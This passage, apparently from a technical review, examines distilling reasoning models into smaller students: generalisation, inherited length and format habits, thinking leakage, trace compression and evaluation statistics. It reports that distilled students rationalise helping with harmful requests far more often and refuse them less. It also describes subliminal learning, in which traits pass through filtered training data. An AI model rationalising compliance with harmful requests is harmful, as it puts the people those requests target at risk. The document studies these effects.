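DeepSeek's version beat the base model at every k. On AIME 2025, it reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did not improve even with 512 attempts. The reasoning-only student also started ahead, with a pass@1 of 68% on MATH-500 against the base model's 60%, but the base model overtook it as k grew.

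The losses were on hard problems. Of 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only student never solved seven of them, while DeepSeek's version never solved two. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning patterns alone make a student more reliable, and that only new knowledge extends what it can solve.

If that is right, the behavioural hypothesis described earlier explains only part of what distillation does. Most experiments behind it measured pass@1 or averages over a few attempts, and better habits are enough to raise those scores. Students could therefore gain almost as much from traces with wrong answers, or from traces for problems they could already solve, and still miss the benefit at large k.

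But the two distilled students differed in much more than new knowledge. The reasoning-only student had a different teacher and at most 30,000 traces, all for problems from MATH. Luo and colleagues found that another 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 32,000 of R1's traces to get slightly above its original score, so the reasoning-only student may have had too little data. A better control would give both students the same number of R1's traces and vary only whether the base model could already solve the problems. The experiment also covered only mathematics and small models. The results are evidence against the claim that a student learns only behaviour, but they don't establish that knowledge explains the rest.

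### Why distilled models explore more

The student can't have learned much new mathematics from the 920 traces that Hu and colleagues used, yet its pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 74.7%. The best model trained by reinforcement learning reached 53.4%, and the base model 27.9%. Eight attempts are too few to find the limit of what a model can solve, but the gap suggests that the distilled student tried a more useful variety of approaches.

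The distilled student also often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in its answers, like R1. The models trained by reinforcement learning hardly ever did, and mostly worked through a fixed series of steps, like the base model. Using GPT-4o to label the answers, Hu and colleagues counted about eight new approaches and eight moments of checking or doubt in each of the student's answers to AIME 2025 problems, far more than in the other models' answers.

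One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward a change of approach only if the model happens to try one, and this base model rarely did. Fine-tuning can teach a change of approach even if the student never tries one, because the loss is highest on words that the student would not have chosen.

Words that express doubt or a change of approach account for only part of the benefit of distillation. When Hu and colleagues blocked the student from writing them, its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, which still matched the best model trained by reinforcement learning. The student still changed approach, though about half as often, and sometimes expressed its doubts in Chinese instead.

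Longer answers have more room for new approaches, so the per-answer counts don't prove that exploration caused the higher scores. The contrast may also be weaker in larger models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, learned to reflect through reinforcement learning alone and scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, about two points below R1.

### Whether the skill carries over to other subjects

Ren and colleagues show that whether a model generalises after fine-tuning on reasoning traces can depend on when the researchers stop training. A common argument for reinforcement learning is that it teaches skills that generalise, while fine-tuning makes a model memorise its examples. Ren and colleagues trace this view to a 2025 study of synthetic tasks.

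After one pass over 20,000 mathematics traces, Qwen3-14B-Base improved at mathematics but gained little in programming and science and got worse at following instructions. In a run of eight passes, several of these scores fell and then rose above their original level. The 17.6-point gain on LiveCodeBench described earlier came from this longer run, although the training data contained no programming problems. Answers became much longer early in training and then shortened as accuracy recovered.

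With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, training for eight passes over 2,500 traces scored higher on LiveCodeBench (51.7%) than training for one pass over 20,000 (45.4%). Researchers who stop after one pass can therefore mistake unfinished training for a failure to generalise.

The transfer also requires good solutions and a sufficiently capable student. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and a student with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test. Training can also transfer unwanted behaviour. After training on the mathematics traces, 67% of the larger model's responses to harmful requests contained a rationalisation for helping, such as an educational purpose, compared with 6% before.

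Mistral's experiments suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning carry over between mathematics and code about as much as those from distillation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the LiveCodeBench score of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model by 15.6 points, or 78% of the gain from training on code. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, mathematics traces gave 60% of the gain from code traces. Reinforcement learning on code gave 58% of the AIME gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics, while for traces the figure was 89%. The two studies used different models and data, so these figures don't show that either method generalises better.

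Ren and colleagues also compared the methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same questions, batch size and number of updates. Fine-tuning on traces did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, including LiveCodeBench, but the results for general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that fine-tuning is better in general, because the total computation differed and reinforcement learning depends heavily on its settings.

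### The cost of the teacher

Kim and colleagues describe distillation versus reinforcement learning as an "apples-to-oranges comparison", because reinforcement learning uses only what the student already has, while distillation brings in a stronger teacher model. The teacher also costs money to train, and the comparisons usually leave that cost out. The Qwen team's figure of 1,800 GPU hours for distillation, for example, doesn't include training the teacher.

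How much the compute used to train the teacher matters depends on how often a developer uses the teacher. On-policy distillation saved the Qwen team 16,120 GPU hours on one student. If training the teacher had taken an extra 100,000 GPU hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the developer would need to distill seven such students to make up for them. The Qwen team distilled six smaller models from its large ones, and users needed the large models anyway. A developer who downloads someone else's teacher spends compute on running it but not on training it.

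A developer without access to a suitable teacher has to train one first, which is hard to do without reinforcement learning. R1, Magistral Medium and the large Qwen3 models all gained much of their ability from it. In the largest Qwen3 model, 170 steps of reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%.

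## Length, format and other inherited habits

Fine-tuning trains a student to reproduce every token of the teacher's answer, useful or not, so the student picks up the teacher's habits along with its skill. Length is the easiest habit to measure. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, trained students with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters on shortened reasoning traces. Across all sizes, students trained on one set of traces wrote a median of 1,004 to 1,085 characters of reasoning per question, compared with 685 to 745 for those trained on a shorter set.

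Reinforcement learning is more selective than fine-tuning. Padding appears in both right and wrong answers, so over many samples, rewarding correctness does little to make padding more likely. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* that fine-tuning lacks this selection because it gives padding the same weight as the step that solves the problem.

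### Longer answers and weaker instruction following

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui et al., 2026) used tests of general ability and safety to compare chat models with reasoning models that other developers had built on them by distillation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote about 350 tokens per answer. Its reasoning version, s1.1-32B, wrote about 2,700 tokens of thinking and 640 of final answer. In the table, each chat model comes before the reasoning models built on it. The Live-Bench scores leave out mathematics, coding and reasoning. The last column gives the share of harmful requests the model refused.

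| Model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Live-Bench | IFEval (instructions) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.4% | 36.3% | 67.8% | 95.2% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 39.0% | 20.8% | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1% | 53.9% | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 58.1% | 45.5% | 54.2% | 46.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 43.8% | 34.4% | 37.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.5% | 60.3% | 89.8% | 95.6% |
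| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.6% | 54.1% | 76.9% | 89.2% |

The reasoning models used several times as many tokens and did worse on almost everything in the table. The only gain was one point on MMLU-Pro, by the largest model. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the drop on IFEval to the models thinking about the content of a request and neglecting its format. In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B had to end its response with a set phrase. It planned the content well but added a stray "the" to the last sentence.

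To test whether the thinking itself was the problem, the researchers skipped it by inserting the marker that ends the thinking right after the question. Most of the lost ability did not return. The IFEval score of s1.1-32B rose only from 37.3% to 42.3%, far below the original chat model's 77.3%, and OpenThinker-32B's fell from 54.2% to 37.3%. However, OpenThinker-32B refused 88.5% of harmful requests without thinking, compared with 46.0% with it, so many of its harmful answers depended on the thinking.

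Zhao and colleagues also report that the reasoning models produced longer reasoning on the questions where they did worse than the chat models. Their figures for IFEval show the opposite for both OpenThinker models. Even where the pattern holds, the difficulty of a question could cause both the longer reasoning and the worse result.

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found even larger losses in instruction following after fine-tuning small chat models on Sky-T1, a dataset distilled from the reasoning model QwQ. On English conversations with several rounds of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 76.2% to 31.6% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.8% to 24.5%. The Llama model also got worse at mathematics, losing three points on MATH and five on the AIME.

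But long reasoning does not always weaken instruction following. The team also built reasoning data by having ordinary chat models search through a tree of possible steps, including a step that checks whether the answer meets all the requirements. After training on these data, the Llama model scored 76.6% on the same conversations. Ai2's Think stage, whose data included many examples of following precise instructions, raised the IFEval score. Whether instruction following weakens seems to depend heavily on what the training data leave out.

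### Learning how long to think, but not when

A good solver spends more effort on harder problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues tested whether students learn this by comparing the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1. For six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, it was 0.34, lower than the 0.53 for ordinary chat models from the same families.

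The distilled models wrote about as much as R1 on average, but their lengths on individual problems correlated only weakly with R1's, at 0.32. They had learned the typical length of R1's reasoning better than which problems need more of it.

The comparison with chat models isn't a strict before-and-after test, because DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter student on a raw base model, although the researchers treat the chat models as the students' starting points. All the students are also much smaller than R1, so their size may explain some of the poor allocation. On average, the students were more accurate than the chat models (90.0% compared with 85.7%).

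The researchers also claim that distillation lengthens reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of the problem's difficulty. That number is the slope of a line fitted to average tokens divided by accuracy. It describes the student models' overall efficiency, so it can't show that they lengthened easy and hard answers by the same factor.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, looked inside the traces. They used a language model to convert each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a record of how the reasoning moved through it, by calculating, checking or going back. When people inspected these conversions for problems from MATH-500, they judged about 80% correct. The team defined overthinking as

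(solutions derived after the first correct one) / (all solutions derived).

A trace that gets the right answer at once and then derives it twice more has an overthinking rate of two thirds.

Models distilled from R1 explored, checked, overthought and revisited old attempts more than their base models did. On MATH-500, distillation raised the similarity between the 14-billion-parameter student's pattern of these behaviors and R1's from 0.77 to 0.88. It raised the similarity between their reasoning trees, which reflect how a model divides up a problem, only from 0.715 to 0.728.

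In the team's results, distillation often lowered the share of derived solutions that were correct. The distilled models could then score lower than their base models on MATH-500 but higher on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. A lower share is not a fault in itself, since a model that tries two wrong approaches before finding the right one still answers correctly with a share of one third.

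The shortfall on MATH-500 may also depend on how Zeng and colleagues ran the models. DeepSeek reports 94.3% on that test for its 32-billion-parameter student. Zeng and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so the models always picked the most likely token. The team notes that another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did much worse at that setting.

### Reflection that never reaches an answer

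Some student models keep reflecting until they reach their length limit, which Yin and colleagues call "formalistic long-time thinking". In one of their examples, a model asked to describe a computer science degree without using the words "computer" or "science" found a workable description early on, then went through one "Alternatively" after another and never answered. Another model did the same when translating a polite greeting. A third, working on a probability problem, kept repeating half a sentence about how to count positions around a circle.

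The failure was rare after fine-tuning and common after preference tuning. The team first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on its tree-search data, then applied DPO to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The share of responses with no usable answer changed as follows:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After DPO with the team's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.4% | 31.8% | 5.8% |
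| AIME | 30.0% | 55.0% | 38.3% |
| Planning puzzles | 1.8% | 93.6% | 10.2% |
| Instructions in English | 1.7% | 90.9% | 1.9% |

DPO had made the answers much longer. The fixes included choosing shorter preferred answers, ignoring the opening text that both answers in a pair share, and adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss so that the model kept training on complete answers while it learned preferences. Together, they brought the score for English instructions back from 6.3% to 77.2%, about where it had been before DPO. But the model scored 8.0% on the AIME, compared with 15.0% after fine-tuning alone.

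The results show that a later stage of training can greatly worsen a small model's tendency to reason at length. They are weaker evidence about distillation, because ordinary chat models wrote the training data.

### Reasoning that leaks into direct answers

Hybrid models have a mode that should answer directly, so any long reasoning there is easy to spot. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off and the older chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per answer and scored 24.0%, while the older model averaged 1,729 tokens and scored 6.7%. The difference in length was smaller on MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens and the older model 703.

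In direct mode, Qwen3-8B used words like "wait" and "hmm", which the older model never did. But on MATH-500 it used them less than 1% as often as in thinking mode, so the carryover from thinking mode was mostly extra length.

The team also had a language model judge direct answers from three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. This is weak evidence of leakage because the judge counted any visible chain of thought as reasoning. A step-by-step solution from an ordinary chat model would also count, and the team reports no results for such a model.

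A controlled experiment gives a clearer result. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. They trained one only on direct answers and the other on five R1 reasoning traces for every four direct answers, with labels for the two modes. The table compares the two models' direct answers.

| | Trained on direct answers only | Trained on the mixture |
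|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, score | 53.1% | 77.4% |
| MATH-500, mean length | 430 tokens | 2,971 tokens |
| AIME 2024, score | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| AIME 2024, mean length | 583 tokens | 854 tokens |

On MATH-500, the mixed model's direct answers showed many of R1's habits, using reflection words almost as often per token as its thinking mode did. They were also far more accurate, but used about 10,400 extra tokens for each additional problem solved. On AIME 2024, the direct answers contained little of this reasoning and did not become long, for reasons the paper does not explain, and the score rose by less than one problem in 30.

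The mix and order of the training data can reduce leakage. With 20,000 examples, training on traces first and then on the mixture cut direct answers on MATH-500 to 870 tokens, compared with 2,214 when the team used the mixture from the start. It also helped to use more data, a larger share of direct answers, and different questions for the two modes, whereas SK Telecom used the same questions for both. The team's final recipe shortened direct answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens without losing accuracy. *Path-Lock Expert* instead changes the architecture so that the instruction to think or not selects one route through the network for the whole answer.

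### When the extra length is the source of the gain

The mixed model's results suggest that leaked reasoning can produce most of a gain, but only an intervention can test this directly. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) intervened on three hybrid models, two from the Qwen3 family plus MiniCPM4.1-8B. They trained the models further in direct mode by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or self-distillation, then tested them on 120 competition math problems.

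The method uses activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. For each original model, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 20 while it was thinking and while it was answering directly, and took the difference:

v = mean(thinking) − mean(direct).

They then added a multiple of v to the activations while the original model wrote direct answers. Without any training, this produced 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain from the best training run. In the reverse test, they measured how far training had moved each trained model's direct mode along v and subtracted that shift. This removed 42% to 79% of the gain in the nine versions that had improved and moved towards thinking.

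Shifts in a random direction had almost no effect, so the loss was not simply damage from altering the network. Subtracting the shift did make the models repeat themselves more, but two versions had got worse and moved away from thinking, and undoing their shift improved them. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that much of the gain from reinforcement learning in direct mode comes from leaked thinking.

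At equal accuracy, fine-tuning had moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards thinking as reinforcement learning had. A developer who fine-tunes a hybrid model's direct mode therefore has particular reason to suspect leakage. But the method counts every shift along v as leakage, even if it comes from learning a new way to check an answer. The method also requires a model that already has a thinking mode, so it can't show how much of V3's gain came from length.

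A user may not mind leaked thinking, since the answers are more often correct. The leak matters when the developer sells the mode as fast and cheap, or presents the gain as better direct answering. A practical way to classify extra text is to remove it and check whether the score falls. The recipe that nearly halved the length of direct answers on MATH-500 kept its accuracy, so the text it removed was unnecessary. But when Moonshot AI shortened its reasoning model's answers, accuracy on the AIME fell sharply, so much of the extra length had evidently helped the model answer correctly.

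### Rewriting the traces to be shorter

Developers can also shorten the reasoning before training the student model on it. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B. Two chat models then rewrote each trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps and the final answer. The rewritten traces were between 9% and 21% of the original length.

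The table gives overall accuracy for students that had all their weights trained on the Qwen teacher's outputs. The tests cover school mathematics, science, medicine and common sense.

| Student | Full traces | Rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B | Rewritten by Ministral-3-14B | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% | not tested |
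| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |

Rewriting lowered each student's accuracy by three to six points. But across both teachers, it made training two to eight times as fast and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Accuracy fell most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points for the three larger students, perhaps because medical traces are dense with facts and contain less repetition to remove.

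The team also trained students on the original traces cut off at the length of the Ministral rewrites. This usually gave lower accuracy than training on the rewrites, especially for the Llama student and the smallest one. Although the two sets of traces were equally long, the Qwen student with 9 billion parameters wrote a median of 316 tokens of reasoning after training on the cut traces and 148 after training on the rewrites, so a student evidently learns how to finish as well as how much to write.

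Shorter traces improved accuracy in one case. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.2% after training on the Llama rewrites and 67.1% after training on the full traces. The model trained on full traces often hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before reaching an answer, so a higher limit might have reversed the result.

None of these tests includes competition problems or programming. The Qwen teacher's full traces averaged about 1,700 tokens on school-level word problems and 6,900 on graduate-level science questions, so the harder questions may need more of the working that the rewrites removed.

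A length penalty applies to the student's own answers instead of the teacher's. Moonshot AI's version still allows a long answer to a hard problem if no shorter one succeeds. But the penalty requires a round of reinforcement learning, and it lowered the model's scores on the AIME.

### Removing the traces altogether

Removing the reasoning entirely is risky, as the last column of the table shows. Trained without it, Qwen3.5-9B ran to the token limit on 99.9% of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B typically wrote two tokens. This may be because the students were base models that had not yet learned to answer questions directly. Training was more stable with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the Qwen student scored 78.1% without traces and 86.2% with full traces.

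Saini and Pandey (2026), in *ThinkSwitch*, got much better results from answers alone, starting from two finished models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The thinking model answers 15 problems.
2. A program deletes its reasoning and keeps the final answers.
3. The instruct model trains on those answers with a memory-saving form of LoRA.
4. The researchers blend the weights of the updated instruct model and the thinking model to make the next thinking model.

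After training on 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, the instruct model improved from 10 to 20 correct answers out of 30 on the 2026 exam, and the thinking model improved from 14 to 22. On 30 questions about biomedical research, the instruct model improved from 13 to 18. When the researchers left the reasoning in the training data, both models got worse and did not recover. The experiments cost $2.86 in total.

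Doubling a score on 30 problems is unlikely to be luck alone, but the cause is uncertain. The instruct model may have started to write longer solutions or shorter ones, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths. Shorter solutions could have helped if an output limit had been cutting off the model's answers, which might explain why its starting score of 33% is well below the 47.4% that the Qwen team reports for it on the 2025 AIME. In that case, the score could have risen without the model getting better at mathematics. The paper also combines the two models' results into one significance test, which overstates the evidence because the models share weights and were tested on the same problems.

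Fifteen answers can't contain much new mathematics. If the result holds up in a larger test with token counts, it would suggest that a capable chat model can gain a lot from its reasoning counterpart without copying its reasoning trace. Ren and colleagues found almost no such gain when they removed the thinking from about 20,000 examples, but their student was a base model.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

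Developers can see length and format in the training data and filter for them. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that a student model can also acquire traits that its training data show no sign of. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the obsession, even beginning replies with "Purrfect!". Cloud and colleagues reported the same effect with program code and with chains of thought that they had filtered for signs of the trait. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

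R1 and V3 share a base model, so they meet that condition, while Olmo 3 learned from other developers' models and does not. The experiments concern preferences and conduct, so they don't show that mathematical skill or long reasoning can spread this way. The cause is also disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which would make it less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's weights. Its analysis covers only models with public weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It therefore excludes the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues trained through that service, which were among those that showed the effect reliably.

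## How to check a claimed gain

When a chat model scores higher after training on a reasoning model's outputs, the cause may be chance, a change in how the developer ran the test, or test problems in the training data. A developer has to rule these out before asking which part of distillation produced the gain. Many published gains are based on one training run and a test of 30 problems, so these checks can change the conclusion.

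### How large the error bars are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible problems. If a model answers each of n problems once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 40% on the 30 AIME problems from one year, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30) = 0.089, or about 9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's true level could be from about 22% to 58%.

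Developers often run each problem 16 or 64 times and average, which removes only part of the error. With K answers per problem, the squared standard error is

(V + W/K)/n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and W is the average variance of repeated answers to the same problem. In Miller's example, the chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. On 30 problems, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer per problem, 5.6 with 16 answers, and 5.3 with an unlimited number. The remaining error comes from which problems the organisers happened to set, and only more problems can reduce it. Counting 16 answers to 30 problems as 480 independent trials would give a standard error of about 2 points, which is far too small.

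MATH-500 is large enough to detect the gain that DeepSeek measured on V2.5, from 74.6% to 83.2%. The two scores have standard errors of 1.9 and 1.7 points. If we treat them as independent samples, their difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 8.6-point gain is about 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The gain in programming, from 31.1% to 37.4%, is less certain. DeepSeek used LiveCodeBench problems from August to November 2024, which would number roughly 200 at the test's average rate of new problems. With one answer per problem, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, so the gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. A gain of that size would need about 430 problems to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

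Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a true difference of δ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference) / δ².

When accuracy is near 50%, a single answer has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two models' independent answers has a variance of 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level therefore takes 7.84 × 0.5/0.05², or roughly 1,570 problems for each model. With 30 problems, the same test can detect only gains of about 36 points or more with that power.

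### Comparing the models problem by problem

These calculations assume that each model answers a different set of problems. In practice both versions usually take the same test, so a hard set of problems lowers both scores. A paired comparison takes the difference on each problem first and then averages. With one answer per problem, its squared standard error is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/n,

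which shrinks as the two models agree more about which problems are easy.

DeepSeek's second version solved 43 more MATH-500 problems than the first. If the two versions succeeded independently, we would expect about 106 newly solved problems and 63 newly failed ones. Related models are more likely to solve and fail the same problems, so the gain might instead come from 63 newly solved and 20 newly failed, which would reduce its standard error from 2.6 to 1.8 percentage points. DeepSeek reports only the total scores, so outsiders can't calculate the actual standard error.

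Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH-500. For typical pairs of models, the choice of problems caused less than half as much error as the randomness of the answers, so pairing works best with repeated sampling. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, pairing alone lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with repeated sampling lowered it to between 2 and 4.

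The table applies these findings to a 5-point gain near 50%. The second row uses Wang's rule of thumb that a paired difference has about the same variance as one model's score. The third assumes that the choice of problems contributes a fifth of that variance, as the MATH-500 measurements suggest.

| Design | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| Different problems for each model, one answer per problem | 1,570 |
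| Same problems, one answer per problem | about 780 |
| Same problems, many answers per problem | about 160 |

Even the most efficient design needs 150 problems, five times as many as one year of the AIME. With one year's 30 problems, the smallest gain it can detect is about 11 points.

Testing on several benchmarks also raises the risk of a false positive. If a change to the training data has no effect, a developer who tests it on five independent benchmarks still has a 23% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, reanalyses a public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

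### Settings that move the score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models while changing one setting at a time. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, did the same with models distilled from R1, averaging 64 answers per problem in most tests. Repeating their standard test exactly changed AIME scores by at most 1.4 points, but some apparently minor changes to the settings had a larger effect.

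| What changed | Largest reported shift | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, which limits the draw to the likeliest tokens | 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computing cluster | 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Version of the AIME problems, mainly how diagrams appear as text | 3.9 points | Zhu and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the question | under 2 points | Zhu and colleagues |

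Scores also vary with the random seed, which determines which tokens the model samples. For students fine-tuned on reasoning traces, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 typically had a standard deviation of 3 to 9 points across ten seeds. On MATH-500, it was at most 1.4 points across three seeds. They recommend at least ten runs for tests as small as the AIME. They say the choice of evaluation program generally changes scores by only one or two points, but the student s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another. That comparison used only three seeds, so chance could explain much of the gap.

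The team then retested published models under one set of conditions. Most of the models made by applying reinforcement learning to R1's smallest distilled student showed no clear gain over it. Students fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces did better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. Of the two versions of it fine-tuned on traces, OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5% and 26.0%, and s1.1-7B scored 19.0% and 21.0%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on traces can make a small model better at competition mathematics when it is allowed to reason at length, but it does not show that short answers improve.

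A grading program also has to find the answer in the text before it can mark it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer each of 1,319 GSM8K problems once and graded the same text in three ways. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up numbers from intermediate steps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, reports one that had 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) and no false positives on MATH-500.

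Distillation can change how a model formats its answers as well as how well it solves problems, so a strict grader can report a gain even when the mathematics has not improved. Suppose two versions of a model both solve 85% of the problems, but the grader accepts 88% of the first version's correct answers and 98% of the second's. They would score 74.8% and 83.3%, a difference about as large as DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500. Nothing suggests that this happened in DeepSeek's test. A developer can check for this problem by reading a sample of the answers the grader rejected from each version.

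### Limits on answer length

In its tests of V3, DeepSeek limited each model to 8,192 tokens per answer. A model that reaches the limit usually gets no credit, even if its working was correct up to that point. The distilled version of V2.5 averaged 1,510 tokens on MATH-500, so the limit probably cut off few of those answers. AIME problems need longer solutions, so the limit may have lowered V3's score there, but DeepSeek does not report how many of V3's AIME answers reached it.

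Verma measured the effect of the output token limit on Qwen3-8B by changing only that limit. With 256 tokens, the model scored 51.6% on GSM8K, and 59% of its answers were cut off. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%, and only 0.2% were cut off. In thinking mode with the 256-token limit, it used all 256 tokens on thinking and scored 8.4%.

A tight token limit can reverse a comparison between a chat model and a reasoning model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning fell from 72.2% to 53.5% when the researchers limited it to 1,024 tokens. Without the limit, the chat model Phi-4 was already more accurate, at 78.9%, and averaged only 379 tokens. On harder problems, where long reasoning helps more, such a limit could make the chat model look better when it is not.

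Training can also raise a score by teaching the student to finish within the token limit. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the share of answers that reached a 32,000-token limit from 22.6% to 6.5%, while the average length fell from 12,100 to 7,700 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain could therefore come from solutions that the earlier model would have completed with a higher limit.

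Raising the token limit shows whether this is the cause. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled it from 32,000 to 64,000 for a small model distilled from R1. Most answers that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second, so the share of unfinished answers hardly changed.

Developers should report a chat model's scores under both a high token limit and a low one, since a user who wants quick answers cares mainly about accuracy at equal length. Each score should come with the average number of tokens per answer and the share of answers that the limit cut off.

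### Test problems in the training data

Contamination can reach a student through its pre-training, through the questions used for distillation, or through the teacher's memory. Comparing the student before and after distillation does not control for any of these, because distillation may make memorised answers easier to retrieve.

**The student's pre-training.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a test published in May 2025, after both models were released, neither reproduced the rest of any problem.

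| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on the new test. The new problems may be harder, which would explain part of the difference, but difficulty can't explain the word-for-word completions. There is therefore strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised many MATH-500 problems.

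Memorisation can also make a useless training method look effective. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random, its MATH-500 score rose. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a reliable gain. Part of the MATH-500 gain came from the model getting used to the chat template, since the original model already scored much higher without it. Many of the distillation experiments on MATH-500 used Qwen2.5 students, so they need a second test that those students can't have seen.

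The questions used for distillation may include test problems, because large collections of training problems often contain old competitions. *Seirênes* (2026) warns that AIME 2024 may overlap with NuminaMath 1.5, a source for two popular training sets, OpenR1-Math and DAPO-Math-17K. Developers can search for matching text, but a simple search will miss reworded problems.

Yu and colleagues drew their questions from DAPO-Math-17K and tested on AIME 2024, so their main results carry this risk. They also tested on AIME 2026, where correct and incorrect traces again had similar effects. Another of their results is evidence against simple memorisation of answers. After training only on incorrect traces, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems in its training set, whereas a student that had memorised the traces' answers would have repeated the mistakes.

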